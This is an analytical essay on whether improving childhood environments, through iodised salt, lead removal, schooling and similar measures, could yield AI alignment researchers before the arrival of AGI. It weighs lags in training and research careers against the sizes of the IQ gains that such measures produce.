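# Can improving childhood environments produce AI alignment researchers in time?

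## The argument that childhood interventions come too late

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Some people in the field think it lacks insight more than money. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done about a decade of alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this view in *FAQ* (2026), an essay on whether advanced AI will come too soon for genetic methods to help. If they are right, it might help to have more people who can think well about very hard problems, and improving the conditions in which children develop is one way to get them. But a baby born in 2026 turns 20 in 2046, and many people who follow AI expect the outcome, good or bad, to be settled before then.

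The event they usually have in mind is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Writers define AGI differently, and the differences matter here. A forecast of AGI takes the form of an AI timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. The date that matters for alignment research is the slightly different cut-off date, after which further alignment research by humans no longer changes the outcome.

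Researchers usually report gains in cognitive ability in IQ points. An IQ score compares a person's results on reasoning, memory and vocabulary tests with those of other people the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, about one in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. A gain of 3 points is a fifth of a standard deviation. IQ scores don't measure research ability directly. Research also requires wisdom, creativity, persistence and curiosity, which Benson-Tilsen expects to be harder to raise than intelligence.

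An early-life intervention is a change to the prenatal or childhood environment that raises later cognitive ability. The classic example is adding iodine to salt. The fetal brain needs thyroid hormone, which the body makes from iodine, and severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can leave a child with a lasting intellectual disability. Another is removing lead from paint and other household goods, because lead harms children's developing brains, often without symptoms at the time. Schooling also counts, since extra years of it raise scores on tests of cognitive ability.

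### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on such measures for alignment runs as follows.

1. The lag, meaning the time from starting an early-life intervention to the first useful research by the people it affects, is 20 years or more.
2. The cut-off date will probably come sooner than that.
3. Research ability that appears after the cut-off date is worth nothing for alignment.
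4. Other uses of the same money and effort pay off in time.

Therefore early-life interventions cannot matter much for alignment.

Someone who accepts all four premises has good reason to look for other approaches, but the premises differ a lot in how much trust they deserve. The length of the lag is an empirical question and not very contentious, because children take a long time to grow up and research training usually takes several more years. People who disagree about it mostly differ by five years or so.

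Premise 3, that research ability is worth nothing if it arrives after the cut-off date, is true almost by definition. The dispute is therefore over when that date falls, which a forecast of AGI does not determine on its own. The cut-off could come before AGI if narrower AI systems took over alignment research and left people with nothing useful to add. It could also come years after AGI if companies kept the first AGI systems under control and human researchers continued to make discoveries with their help.

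Benson-Tilsen's definition of "actual" AGI closes most of this gap. It requires fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) and the advantages that software has in improving itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks a system with both would likely take over the world shortly after its creation. If so, the cut-off date comes with AGI or very soon after it. A forecaster who means something weaker by the term, such as AI that can do most office jobs, could put AGI much earlier and still agree about the cut-off.

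Premise 2 includes the word "probably" because nobody knows the cut-off date, and a premise about probabilities can only support a conclusion about probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that the cut-off comes before today's babies can do research, their expected contribution to alignment falls by four fifths. Whether the remaining fifth amounts to much depends on how large the contribution would have been without the cut-off, so the conclusion has to be "cannot matter much" and not "cannot matter".

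Without the comparison with other uses of the money (premise 4), the argument shows only that the payoff is small, and a small payoff can be worth buying if it is cheap enough. Some objectors would fund alignment research directly. Others agree that the problem needs smarter people, but would try to make adults smarter instead of waiting for children. Each alternative has to work for the comparison to hold, and Benson-Tilsen doubts both, arguing that extra money does little for alignment research at the moment and that methods for adults might themselves take decades to develop.

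### Who has made it

Benson-Tilsen, who thinks the objection leads people astray, states it most fully in *FAQ*. The objection is aimed at reprogenetics, which means selecting or editing the genomes of future children, and runs roughly as follows: AGI will probably come within a decade or two. Even a cohort of brilliant people born today would still be children by then, or would have barely begun to contribute ideas. The reduction in risk is therefore small, and anyone who wants to amplify human intelligence should work on adults.

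Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this argument, writing that if AGI comes within 15 years, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless". The disagreement is over how confident anyone should be that AGI will come that soon, and how much a benefit is worth if it might not arrive in time.

Benson-Tilsen reports that several funders have declined to pay for reprogenetics because they think AGI is coming too soon for it to matter, and that tens of other people have given the same reason for doubting that it would help. The funders are anonymous, and we can only guess exactly what they believe. Benson-Tilsen supposes that, to be consistent, they would have to put the chance of AGI within 20 years at around 90%, and points out that a 40% chance should lead to a different decision. One reader of the essay doubted that timelines had any real effect, and thought that law and social stigma held the field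 back regardless. That could well be true of some of the funders, since it is probably easier to tell an applicant that the timing is wrong than that the project looks like eugenics.

*New cause area*, posted by Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with limited money and time, proposed that human intelligence amplification deserved more resources. The term covers any method of making people substantially better at hard thinking. Riccardo Zucco replied on the forum in March 2026 that an enhanced human born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If AGI arrived within 15 years, Zucco argued, the new talent would miss the most important period.

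Benson-Tilsen preferred a figure of 15 to 20 years, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who was making significant contributions by about the age of 20. Von Neumann was not a typical case, but advocates of reprogenetics hope for people of that calibre. Direct work on alignment seemed more tractable to Zucco, who thought amplification could still deserve some of the funds as a "secondary strategy" to hedge against uncertainty about the long-term future.

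Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, made this argument in passing in 2023. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had asked on Twitter what research agenda a new organisation for preventing an AI catastrophe should pursue. Yudkowsky recommended human intelligence augmentation, but added "No time for GM kids to grow up" (GM means genetically modified). He then listed ideas for adults, including searching the genomes of geniuses for variants that might still have an effect in a grown brain, and linking dozens of people together through brain implants.

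Even that judgement seems to depend on how long AGI takes to arrive. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) cites Yudkowsky as seeing amplification as a main way out, perhaps the main one, assuming the world first manages to delay AGI for a while.

The worry is older than any of these exchanges. *SRG 4* (2014) is a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which treats AI and the enhancement of human biology as two of several routes to an intellect much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One commenter in the group suggested that extreme biological enhancement might produce people able to solve the problem of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), "assuming we last long enough for them to mature, of course". That caveat could be treated as an aside in 2014, when, according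 to the same post, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI by the middle of the century. A child born that year would be 36 in 2050. Children take just as long to mature now, but human-level AI is expected sooner, so the caveat has become the main objection.

### Genetic and environmental methods

All of these people were writing about genes or biological enhancement in general, and none of them was objecting to environmental measures such as iodised salt. The timing argument still applies to those measures because it doesn't depend on how a child became more able. A girl who grew up without lead in her blood needs as many years to finish school and learn a research field as one whose parents chose her embryo for its genes.

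Environmental interventions are, if anything, slightly better on timing than reprogenetics. The powerful forms of reprogenetics do not exist yet, and the stem cell research they need would add years to the wait for children to grow up. A government can start iodising salt or banning leaded paint now, and some measures also reach children who are already several years old. Environmental programmes might therefore produce their first results some years sooner than these forms of reprogenetics, but most of the 20-year wait would remain.

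Claims about the size of the gain from genetic technologies do not carry over to childhood interventions. Benson-Tilsen aims to let parents give a child an expected IQ of around 175, five standard deviations above average and rarer than one person in a million. According to the summary of Bostrom's book in *SRG 4*, nutrition and similar measures offer modest gains, while genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One proposal in the book is iterated embryo selection, which would fit many rounds of selection into a single generation. By comparison, a commenter in the reading group put the average gain from iodine at 3 to 4 points.

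The large claims about genetic methods rest on techniques that nobody can yet use. *Embryo selection*, a long review on the website of the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, describes the simplest method. A clinic fertilises a few eggs, sequences a few cells from each embryo, ranks the embryos by a score that predicts the trait from many genetic variants, and implants the highest-ranked first. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) judged that this alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, and described genetic methods as a complement to education and nutrition.

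The forum thread included a direct comparison of the two kinds of intervention. Tyler Kolota commented that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to end childhood lead poisoning, can raise IQ for less than about a dollar a point, and doubted that any intervention could do better. Kolota didn't explain how the figure was calculated. TsviBT replied that if the figure was right, lead removal was a fantastic intervention and should be another high priority, but that humanity also particularly needed more exceptionally smart people. TsviBT added, "You can't double-remove lead from the environment." Once a child is no longer exposed to lead, removing more can't raise IQ any further, whereas parents could in principle keep choosing genes for further gains.

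Kolota answered that the world may be held back more by a failure to put existing ideas into practice than by a lack of new ones, in which case a higher average would matter more than a few geniuses. That is plausible for the world economy but less convincing for alignment, where a small number of researchers are trying to produce new ideas and a higher average helps mainly by adding to the number of people at the top.

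The replies to the timing argument are weaker when applied to childhood interventions. When advocates of reprogenetics write that a benefit four decades away is still worth having, they are imagining a generation with many more first-rate minds. A gain of a few IQ points across a population is a much smaller benefit with the same chance of arriving too late, so its expected value is lower. Benson-Tilsen also replies that a credible plan for making people much smarter could weaken the motive to build AGI even before the children grew up, but a salt iodisation programme seems unlikely to have that effect.

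### The children's own sake

The four premises do not bear on whether these measures are worth doing for the children's sake. The Center for Global Development estimates in *Why Ending Childhood Lead Poisoning is a Top-Tier Global Development Challenge* that roughly one in three of the world's children have lead poisoning. It says that lead damages their health and education, and that the problem is unusually tractable for modest sums. These reasons do not depend on AGI, and TsviBT similarly claims that reprogenetics would be good for children and parents even without any risk from AI, though this is far more controversial.

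A related argument does apply to the children's welfare, but it is weaker. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* addresses donors who give priority to people alive now or soon. It separates fast interventions such as pain relief, whose benefits come at once and then stop, from slow ones such as education, whose benefits come partly through higher earnings years later. If AGI might transform the economy or end human life in the meantime, some of those later benefits may never come, so the paper recommends a marginal shift of money towards fast interventions. Preventing lead poisoning also has some early benefits, because it improves children's health and makes learning easier during childhood.

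Governments and charities already have these reasons to pay for iodine and lead programmes, so any help to alignment can come as a side effect at no extra cost. The comparison with other uses of the money therefore matters mainly for funds that somebody would move into such programmes for the sake of alignment, and for people choosing between careers in childhood programmes and in alignment.

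## How long it takes a child to become a working researcher

Under Premise 1, the lag is at least 20 years. This covers the time needed to launch the programme, get it to families and complete a pregnancy, and then for the child to go through school, learn to do research and discover something useful. The evidence on research careers applies to both reprogenetics and early-life interventions.

### Iodised salt in the United States

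The early steps are easiest to see in the history of iodised salt in the United States. Goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that iodine deficiency can cause, used to be common in parts of the country where soil and water contain little iodine. In 1917 the doctors David Marine and Oliver Kimball began giving iodine to schoolgirls in Akron, Ohio, to test whether it prevented goitre, and it did. Seven years later the Morton Salt Company started selling iodised salt nationwide, though no federal law required it to. Iodised salt spread quickly.

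Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used this sudden change to estimate iodine's effect on children's later ability. They identified where people had lacked iodine before 1924 from army doctors' records of goitre among men examined during the First World War. To measure ability, they used the records of men who enlisted in the Second World War. The Army tended to send recruits with higher test scores to its Air Forces, so they used a man's chance of being assigned there as a proxy for his score.

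The three economists then compared men born before salt was iodised with men born after, both in places with little natural iodine and in places with plenty. Iodised salt should have made little difference where people already got enough iodine, so if recruits born after iodisation did better there than those born before, the cause was probably something else, such as better schools or a change in Army policy. Any additional improvement in the low-iodine places is the estimated effect of the salt.

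Iodisation raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the worst deficiency, which averages to a little under 4 points over the whole country. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because converting Air Forces assignments into IQ points requires assumptions about how strictly the Army selected on test scores. The low-iodine areas might also have been catching up for other reasons. Feyrer and colleagues also found that the salt increased thyroid-related deaths, mostly among older people in the areas that had been short of iodine.

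Military records leave out nearly all women, but a second group of economists found that iodised salt affected them as well. *When It Rains It Pours*, by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, compared people whose mothers were pregnant after iodised salt went on sale with people born slightly earlier, across states with more and less iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11%, and young women accounted for most of the economic gains. This makes it more likely that the change in the recruits was real, although income depends on much besides cognitive ability.

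The first children whose mothers could have eaten iodised salt throughout pregnancy were born in 1925 and turned 18 in 1943, about 19 years after the programme began. The programme started unusually fast because salt passes through few factories and iodine is cheap. Removing lead can take much longer. American regulators began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, but the final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect only in 1996, and many children who grew up during the phase-out got only part of the benefit.

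### From school-leaver to researcher

An 18-year-old recruit is still some way from doing research. One rough guide to how far is the age at which people finish a doctorate, the usual training for a research career. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*, which uses the US Survey of Earned Doctorates, gives a median age in 2024 of 31.4 across all subjects, 30.7 in science and engineering, 30.8 in computer and information sciences, and 29.3 in mathematics and statistics. Only 0.7% of all recipients were 25 or under, and even in computing and mathematics the share was 1.5%.

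These ages have not risen recently. Hoffer and Welch, of the research organisation NORC, reported a median age of 31.8 for science and engineering in 2003, about a year above the 2024 figure, though the field definitions have changed since then.

The age at doctorate is a rather late marker for the start of useful work. Doctoral students usually publish before they graduate, and many people in alignment never take a doctorate. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that most were under 30, so they had entered the field before the age at which a typical American scientist finishes training. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, yet 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents volunteered through a post on the forum LessWrong, which may have attracted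 younger people, but the sample included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and several specialist groups.

Fellowships are one of the main ways into the field. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places about 120 fellows with research mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* doesn't give ages, but it breaks down applicants by education. From the sixth cohort to the tenth, which ran in summer 2026, between 35% and 44% of applicants had a bachelor's degree as their highest level of education. Someone who goes straight through school and university can have that degree at 21 or 22. The fellows MATS accepts may be more experienced than its applicants, but a person in their early twenties can be a serious candidate.

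The same may not hold in the 2050s, because alignment is a young field and young fields tend to suit young people. To study science and technology more broadly, the economist Benjamin Jones collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning research and inventors made the major technological advances of the 20th century (*Age and Great Invention*, 2008). About 42% of these achievements came in people's thirties and 30% in their forties. Only 7% came at age 26 or younger, and none before 19.

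These ages rose over the century, partly because the population got older, which left fewer young people to make discoveries. Jones separated this effect from changes in individual careers by combining the ages of American innovators with census data on the ages of the population. He estimated that people who went on to make great advances typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. The age of peak ability to make such an advance rose from around 30 to nearly 40. The Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011), a summary of later work that Jones co-authored, describes the same shift among science laureates. Before 1905, about a fifth of them did their prize-winning work before 30, and by 2000 almost none did.

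Jones's explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can do new research, because it may first need to understand the previous generation's solutions. Several pieces of evidence fit this. Nobel laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. Future laureates who were between degrees when a world war broke out got their doctorates about two years later than usual, so they seem to have made up the lost training instead of skipping it. Ordinary inventors have also been getting older at their first patent, working in larger teams and switching fields less often. If people train for longer and still end up more specialised, the amount to learn has probably grown.

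The exception is physics, where great contributors became younger in the early 20th century. Their ages reached a minimum in the late 1920s, as quantum mechanics took its settled form. Existing theory had failed, so newcomers had less to learn before they could work on open problems. Once the new theory was established, ages began to rise again. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Bruce Weinberg report that since 1980, physicists have done their Nobel-winning work at a mean age of 48.

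Alignment in the 2020s looks more like physics in the 1920s than like physics now. If the field still exists in 2050, it may have accumulated decades of results, and a newcomer might not catch up until age 30. But much of today's work may turn out to be irrelevant to the AI systems of that time, which would keep the training short.

Jones's figures describe exceptional achievements, but most useful research isn't exceptional. A 24-year-old can contribute by running a careful experiment on how a model behaves. The age of peak achievement matters more if alignment needs a few deep new ideas. If that age stays near 40, a child born in 2028 will reach it in 2068.

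### How short the wait can be

Some people do notable research much earlier. The philosopher Saul Kripke published an important proof in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, at 18. Claude Shannon was 21 when he wrote the master's thesis that showed how to design switching circuits with algebra. Lawrence Bragg worked out at 22 how to use X-rays to find the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. In 2025, 17-year-old Hannah Cairo disproved the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematical analysis.

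Kripke and Cairo worked on problems that require little equipment and do not take years of background reading in several subjects. Bragg was lucky to start work on the diffraction of X-rays by crystals only months after its discovery. Parts of alignment are also new and have similarly low requirements, so a person could make a first contribution at 20 or even younger.

Advocates of reprogenetics could reasonably plan around early starts like von Neumann's, but such cases matter less for early-life interventions. A programme that raises the average child's IQ by a few points mostly produces people who develop at the usual pace. A generation raised with better nutrition would include some prodigies, but most of them would have been prodigies anyway.

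The table adds up the parts of the lag for an intervention that begins before birth. In the fast case, the programme reaches pregnant women at once and the child does useful research at 20. In the middle case, the programme takes three years to get running, and the child later completes a first degree, spends two years on a master's course or fellowship, and takes two more years to produce something useful. In the slow case, the programme takes ten years to reach the family, and the first useful result comes three years after a doctorate. The durations are rough assumptions, except for the length of pregnancy and the age at doctorate.

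| Part of the lag | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and rollout | 0 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Pregnancy (rounded up) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birth to end of school or first degree | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Research training | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Entering the field to a useful result | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **21** | **30** | **45** |

Premise 1 therefore holds for anything that has to happen before birth. Even the fast case takes 21 years, and it assumes an immediate rollout and an unusually precocious researcher. Thirty years seems a better guess for a typical person. The forum estimates for genetic enhancement were lower partly because they started from a child born today, which leaves out the time for policy, rollout and pregnancy.

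### Treating older children

The premise is much weaker for interventions on children who are already growing up. The next table shows the number of years from when a child receives the treatment to their first useful research, using the same three starting ages of 20, 26 and 34. It leaves out the time needed for policy and rollout.

| Age when the treatment reaches the child | Research from 20 | Research from 26 | Research from 34 |
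|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | 21 years | 27 years | 35 years |
| 5 | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

A measure that made 16-year-olds better at thinking in 2027 could affect research by the late 2030s, and in a few cases by 2031. Such a measure is hard to find. Iodine matters most during pregnancy, and lead does much of its damage to young children, so correcting iodine deficiency or preventing lead exposure at 16 comes too late for most of the benefit. Schooling is the obvious candidate for teenagers.

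Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. They could not just compare people who had more schooling with people who had less, because children who already score well tend to stay in education longer. Instead they gathered studies with three designs that try to get round this problem:

- In the first design, researchers compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The older ones in such a pair had an extra year of school at nearly the same age, and the estimated gain was 5.2 IQ points.
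- In the second, they used laws that changed how long children had to stay in school, and found about 2.1 points for each extra year.
- In the third, they tested people before and after they had received different amounts of education, and adjusted for the earlier score. The gain was 1.2 points a year.

The largest figure is the least useful here because it comes from tests taken at about age ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study with this design that checked whether the advantage lasted into adulthood. The studies of changes in the law are more informative because those changes mostly affected teenagers, and the researchers tested them as adults. In Norway, for example, a reform in the 1960s added two years of compulsory schooling, and municipalities introduced it at different times. Men who grew up under the new rules scored about 3.7 points higher on the military's intelligence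 test for each additional year of school.

The reforms affected children at ages from 7.5 to 19, and the estimated gain rose slightly with age, from about 1.8 points at the youngest to 2.2 at the oldest. This is encouraging for late interventions, but the estimate of the trend is very imprecise. The data are also compatible with the gain falling by around 0.4 points for each year of age, which over that range would add up to more than the whole average effect. The safest reading is that schooling in the mid-teens can still raise test scores, but nobody knows whether it raises them as much as schooling at eight.

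There are two reasons to doubt that these gains would produce much research. First, longer compulsory schooling only affects children who would otherwise have left, and most future researchers would have stayed anyway. Second, the evidence on higher education, which is more relevant to them, is weaker. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a response to Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, argues that adjusting for an earlier test doesn't fully adjust for earlier ability. Suppose two 18-year-olds get the same score and only one goes to university. Because no test is perfectly accurate, the one who goes is more likely to be the one whose score understated their ability. A later test will then show a gap between them that university did not create. Once the model accounts for this, the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks.

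The other doubt is whether education improves general ability or only particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different cognitive tests at about 70. People with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the pattern fitted improvements in particular skills better than a rise in the general ability that all the tests share. Particular skills can be useful to a researcher, but the hope is that people will become better at unfamiliar problems, and a gain confined to practised skills would do less for that.

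Keeping teenagers in school could also help research by giving able children the qualifications they need to enter it. In a country where many such children leave at 14 to earn money, this might matter more than a gain of a couple of IQ points. The wait would be about 10 to 15 years, short enough that premise 1 would not apply, although such a programme would widen access to research more than it would raise cognitive ability.

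### When the workforce changes

Even after the lag, the first researchers to have benefited will be a small minority of the field. Suppose a programme starts in 2027 and covers every pregnancy from then on. The first children to benefit throughout pregnancy are born in 2028 and turn 22 in 2050. Suppose also that researchers are aged 25 to 45, with equal numbers at each of those 21 ages, and that all grew up in places the programme covers.

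In 2050 none of these researchers will have benefited from the programme, because its oldest beneficiaries will be 22. In 2060 the oldest will be 32, so the programme will have reached those aged 25 to 32, or 8 of the 21 age groups (38%). By 2070 the oldest will be 42 and the share will be 18 of 21 (86%). The share will not reach 100% until 2073, 46 years after the start.

| Whom the programme reaches | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
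|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone born from 2028 | 0% | 38% | 86% |
| A tenth of those born in 2028, rising steadily to everyone born in 2037 | 0% | 17% | 64% |
| Everyone aged 5 or under in 2028, and all later births | 14% | 62% | 100% |
| Everyone aged 12 or under in 2028, and all later births | 48% | 95% | 100% |
| Everyone aged 16 or under in 2028, and all later births | 67% | 100% | 100% |

Taking ten years to reach full coverage more than halves the share in 2060. Including older children also clearly raises it, but the percentages include everyone the programme has reached, however little they gained, so someone who stopped breathing in lead at 12 counts the same as someone who never breathed it in.

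New cohorts also make up a field's workforce sooner when its researchers are younger. Berg and colleagues found that roughly half of alignment researchers were under 30. If half were aged 25 to 29 and the rest were spread evenly up to 45, people born under a programme covering all births from 2028 would make up 59% of researchers in 2060 instead of 38%, but still none in 2050.

Real programmes will also miss most future researchers, who come from many countries and often from families that already have iodised salt and little lead at home. If a programme covered the birthplaces of a tenth of future researchers, and researchers' ages were evenly spread, it would have reached about 4% of the research workforce in 2060 and 9% in 2070.

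## How much research ability a childhood intervention adds

Improving childhood environments in wealthy countries would probably add a few IQ points at most, far less than people claim for genetic methods. A gain that small makes a wait of 20 or 30 years harder to accept. The iodised salt study found a larger gain, about 15 IQ points, in the parts of America that were most deficient in iodine in the 1920s, but few future alignment researchers are likely to grow up with a deficiency that severe.

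### What leaded petrol cost

The largest estimate for a wealthy country concerns lead. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead in their first years. They started with a national health survey's blood tests of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. Good national data don't exist for earlier years, so they estimated exposure back to 1940 from leaded petrol consumption, using its relationship to children's blood lead. They then converted exposure into IQ points using an earlier analysis that pooled studies of children from several countries.

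The average loss was 2.6 points per person, but it was 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970, when leaded petrol use peaked. Over 90% of Americans born from 1951 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, which was the official level of concern in 2015.

These losses are estimates from a model rather than measured differences in test scores between generations. The conversion into IQ points relies on studies that compare children with different blood lead levels. Those children often differ in other ways, such as family income, and researchers can only partly adjust for this, so the estimates could be too high. But McFarland and colleagues think they probably underestimated the loss, because a blood test doesn't fully capture how much lead a child has absorbed over the years.

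Even if the estimate is right, most of the benefit has already happened. Only 1.4% of American children born between 2011 and 2015 had more than 5 micrograms. According to *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*, regulators set the official reference value, now 3.5, at the 97.5th percentile of young children. About one child in 40 therefore has more lead than that. No level is known to be safe, but suppose each microgram lowers IQ by half a point. Removing all the lead from a child at the reference value would then add less than 2 points, and most children would gain less.

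An American who is 25 in 2026 was born in 2001, well after leaded petrol was phased out, so the youngest American alignment researchers already have most of the benefit of lower lead exposure. The remaining losses are largely in poorer countries. McFarland and colleagues cite a United Nations Children's Fund estimate that 800 million children worldwide have high lead exposure, much of it from poorly regulated industries such as battery recycling.

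### Mild iodine deficiency and family income

Some iodine deficiency remains in wealthy countries. *Iodine deficiency in pregnant women in Sweden*, a national study, reports mild deficiency. Correcting mild deficiency may not help, though, even if correcting severe deficiency does.

The best trial so far of iodine supplements in pregnancy found no benefit to children's IQ. Researchers in Bangalore and Bangkok gave 832 pregnant women either 200 micrograms of iodine a day or a placebo, starting at about 11 weeks of pregnancy. They tested 313 of the children at age five or six. Those whose mothers had taken iodine scored 0.7 points lower on verbal IQ and 1.6 points lower on performance IQ, which covers tasks such as puzzles and patterns. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but given the margins of error, a benefit above 1.5 points on either measure is unlikely.

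Many of the Indian women already had enough iodine, so Verhagen, Gowachirapant and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data from the Thai women alone in *Iodine Supplementation in Mildly Iodine-Deficient Pregnant Women*. The Thai women's median urinary iodine was 112 micrograms per litre, below the 150 that the World Health Organization considers adequate in pregnancy but well above the 50 that marks severe deficiency. Again, the children whose mothers took iodine did no better than the others.

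This result is weaker than it sounds, because only 157 Thai children took the tests, too few to detect even a 5-point difference reliably. Iodine levels in the placebo group also rose to roughly the adequate level later in pregnancy, so the two groups differed less than the researchers intended. *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*, a more recent review, still treats the effect under mild deficiency as uncertain. A gain of about a point is possible, but a repeat of the 15-point gain from the 1920s looks very unlikely.

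Poverty is another obvious target, since poor children score lower on average. The Baby's First Years trial tested whether lack of money itself causes the gap. In 2018 and 2019, the researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the US poverty line shortly after they gave birth. They randomly assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20 a month, with no conditions on how to spend it.

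*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at age four, when families in the first group had received about $16,000. The researchers found no significant difference on any of the seven outcomes they had chosen in advance, which included vocabulary, early literacy and executive function (the ability to hold rules in mind and switch between them). The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to 3 IQ points, so it could have missed a smaller one. But the estimates show no sign of a smaller effect, since only two of the six outcomes on which the researchers had predicted a benefit moved in the predicted direction.

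Noble and colleagues suggest that the payments may have been too small, or that the pandemic and the accompanying government aid diluted their effect. Benefits might also appear later. Baby's First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), an analysis plan, covers follow-ups at ages six and eight, but Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* includes no results on children's cognition after age four. DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a September 2026 notice from a population research institute at Duke University, reports the newest finding, that the larger payments slightly changed a marker of biological ageing. The change may be good for the children's health, but the marker doesn't measure cognition.

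### Fade-out

A programme can also raise children's scores, but most of the gain may disappear as they grow up, which researchers call fade-out. Only the gain that lasts into adulthood matters for alignment research. If a programme puts a child 6 points ahead at age six and 1 point ahead at 26, it should be counted as adding 1 point.

The Promotion of Breastfeeding Intervention Trial (PROBIT) in Belarus shows how large the drop can be, and how hard it is to interpret. Researchers randomly assigned some of 31 maternity hospitals and their local clinics to train staff to encourage longer and more exclusive breastfeeding. They enrolled 17,046 healthy babies in 1996 and 1997. The training increased exclusive breastfeeding. Among the children tested at 16, 45% of those from the trained hospitals had received only breast milk for at least three months, compared with 7% of the others.

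At six and a half, children from the trained hospitals were 5.9 IQ points ahead, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 point behind to nearly 13 points ahead. Yang, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Breastfeeding during infancy and neurocognitive function in adolescence*, retested 13,427 of the children at 16. The overall lead was 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.3, and the only fairly clear benefit was 1.4 points on verbal tasks.

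Some of that drop may come from differences in testing rather than fade-out. The doctors who tested the younger children knew which hospitals had received the training, and may have scored their own patients generously. The 16-year-olds took a different test, on a computer, with no doctor in the room. This removed the bias but probably made the scores noisier, since teenagers may not try hard when nobody is watching. Whichever explanation is right, the later figure is the better guide to adult ability.

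The benefit could be smaller still in richer countries. Brenøe, Stearns and Martin (2026), in *Causal effects of breastfeeding promotion on child health*, reanalysed PROBIT and found no significant effects on cognition. They also found that breast milk mostly replaced water and juice in Belarus. In the United States, the usual alternative is infant formula, which is much more nutritious. They make this point about weight gain, but it presumably applies to the brain too.

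Several things could explain why gains fade. Children who missed a programme may catch up once they start school. Yang and colleagues cite twin and adoption studies in which genes account for about 40% of the variation in cognitive ability in childhood and about 80% in adulthood. They also suggest that schools and friends may come to matter more than the early home.

IQ gains from early childhood programmes sometimes fade only partly. Starting in the 1970s, the Abecedarian Project in North Carolina gave poor children full-time educational childcare from infancy until they began school. At three they were well over 10 IQ points ahead of a randomly chosen comparison group. At 21 they were still about 4 points ahead and more likely to have gone to a four-year college. This is an unusually good result, but the study included about 110 children, and the programme was expensive and lasted five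 years. The treated group's average IQ at 21 was also only about 90, far below the scores typical of researchers.

The benefits of preventing damage may last longer than those of adding stimulation. McFarland and colleagues write that the deficits from early lead exposure largely persist and sometimes get worse, and the iodised salt study measured its effect in men old enough to join the army. If so, wealthy countries have mostly completed the interventions with the most durable effects.

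### The top of the distribution

A 3-point gain would be trivial for most people. But if alignment depends on people of exceptional ability, a small rise in the average can matter more. Scores become rarer so quickly toward the top that raising everyone's score slightly moves many people over a high threshold, compared with the few who were already above it.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *z* be the threshold and *d* the gain, both in standard deviations, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people who score below *x*. The number of people above the threshold then rises by the factor

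(1 − *F*(*z* − *d*)) / (1 − *F*(*z*)).

An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average. A gain of 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, raises the share of people above that threshold from 0.135% to 0.256%, a factor of about 1.9. The table gives the corresponding factor for other gains and thresholds.

| Gain for everyone | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
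| 3 points | 1.58 | 1.89 | 2.28 |
| 6 points | 2.41 | 3.45 | 5.02 |

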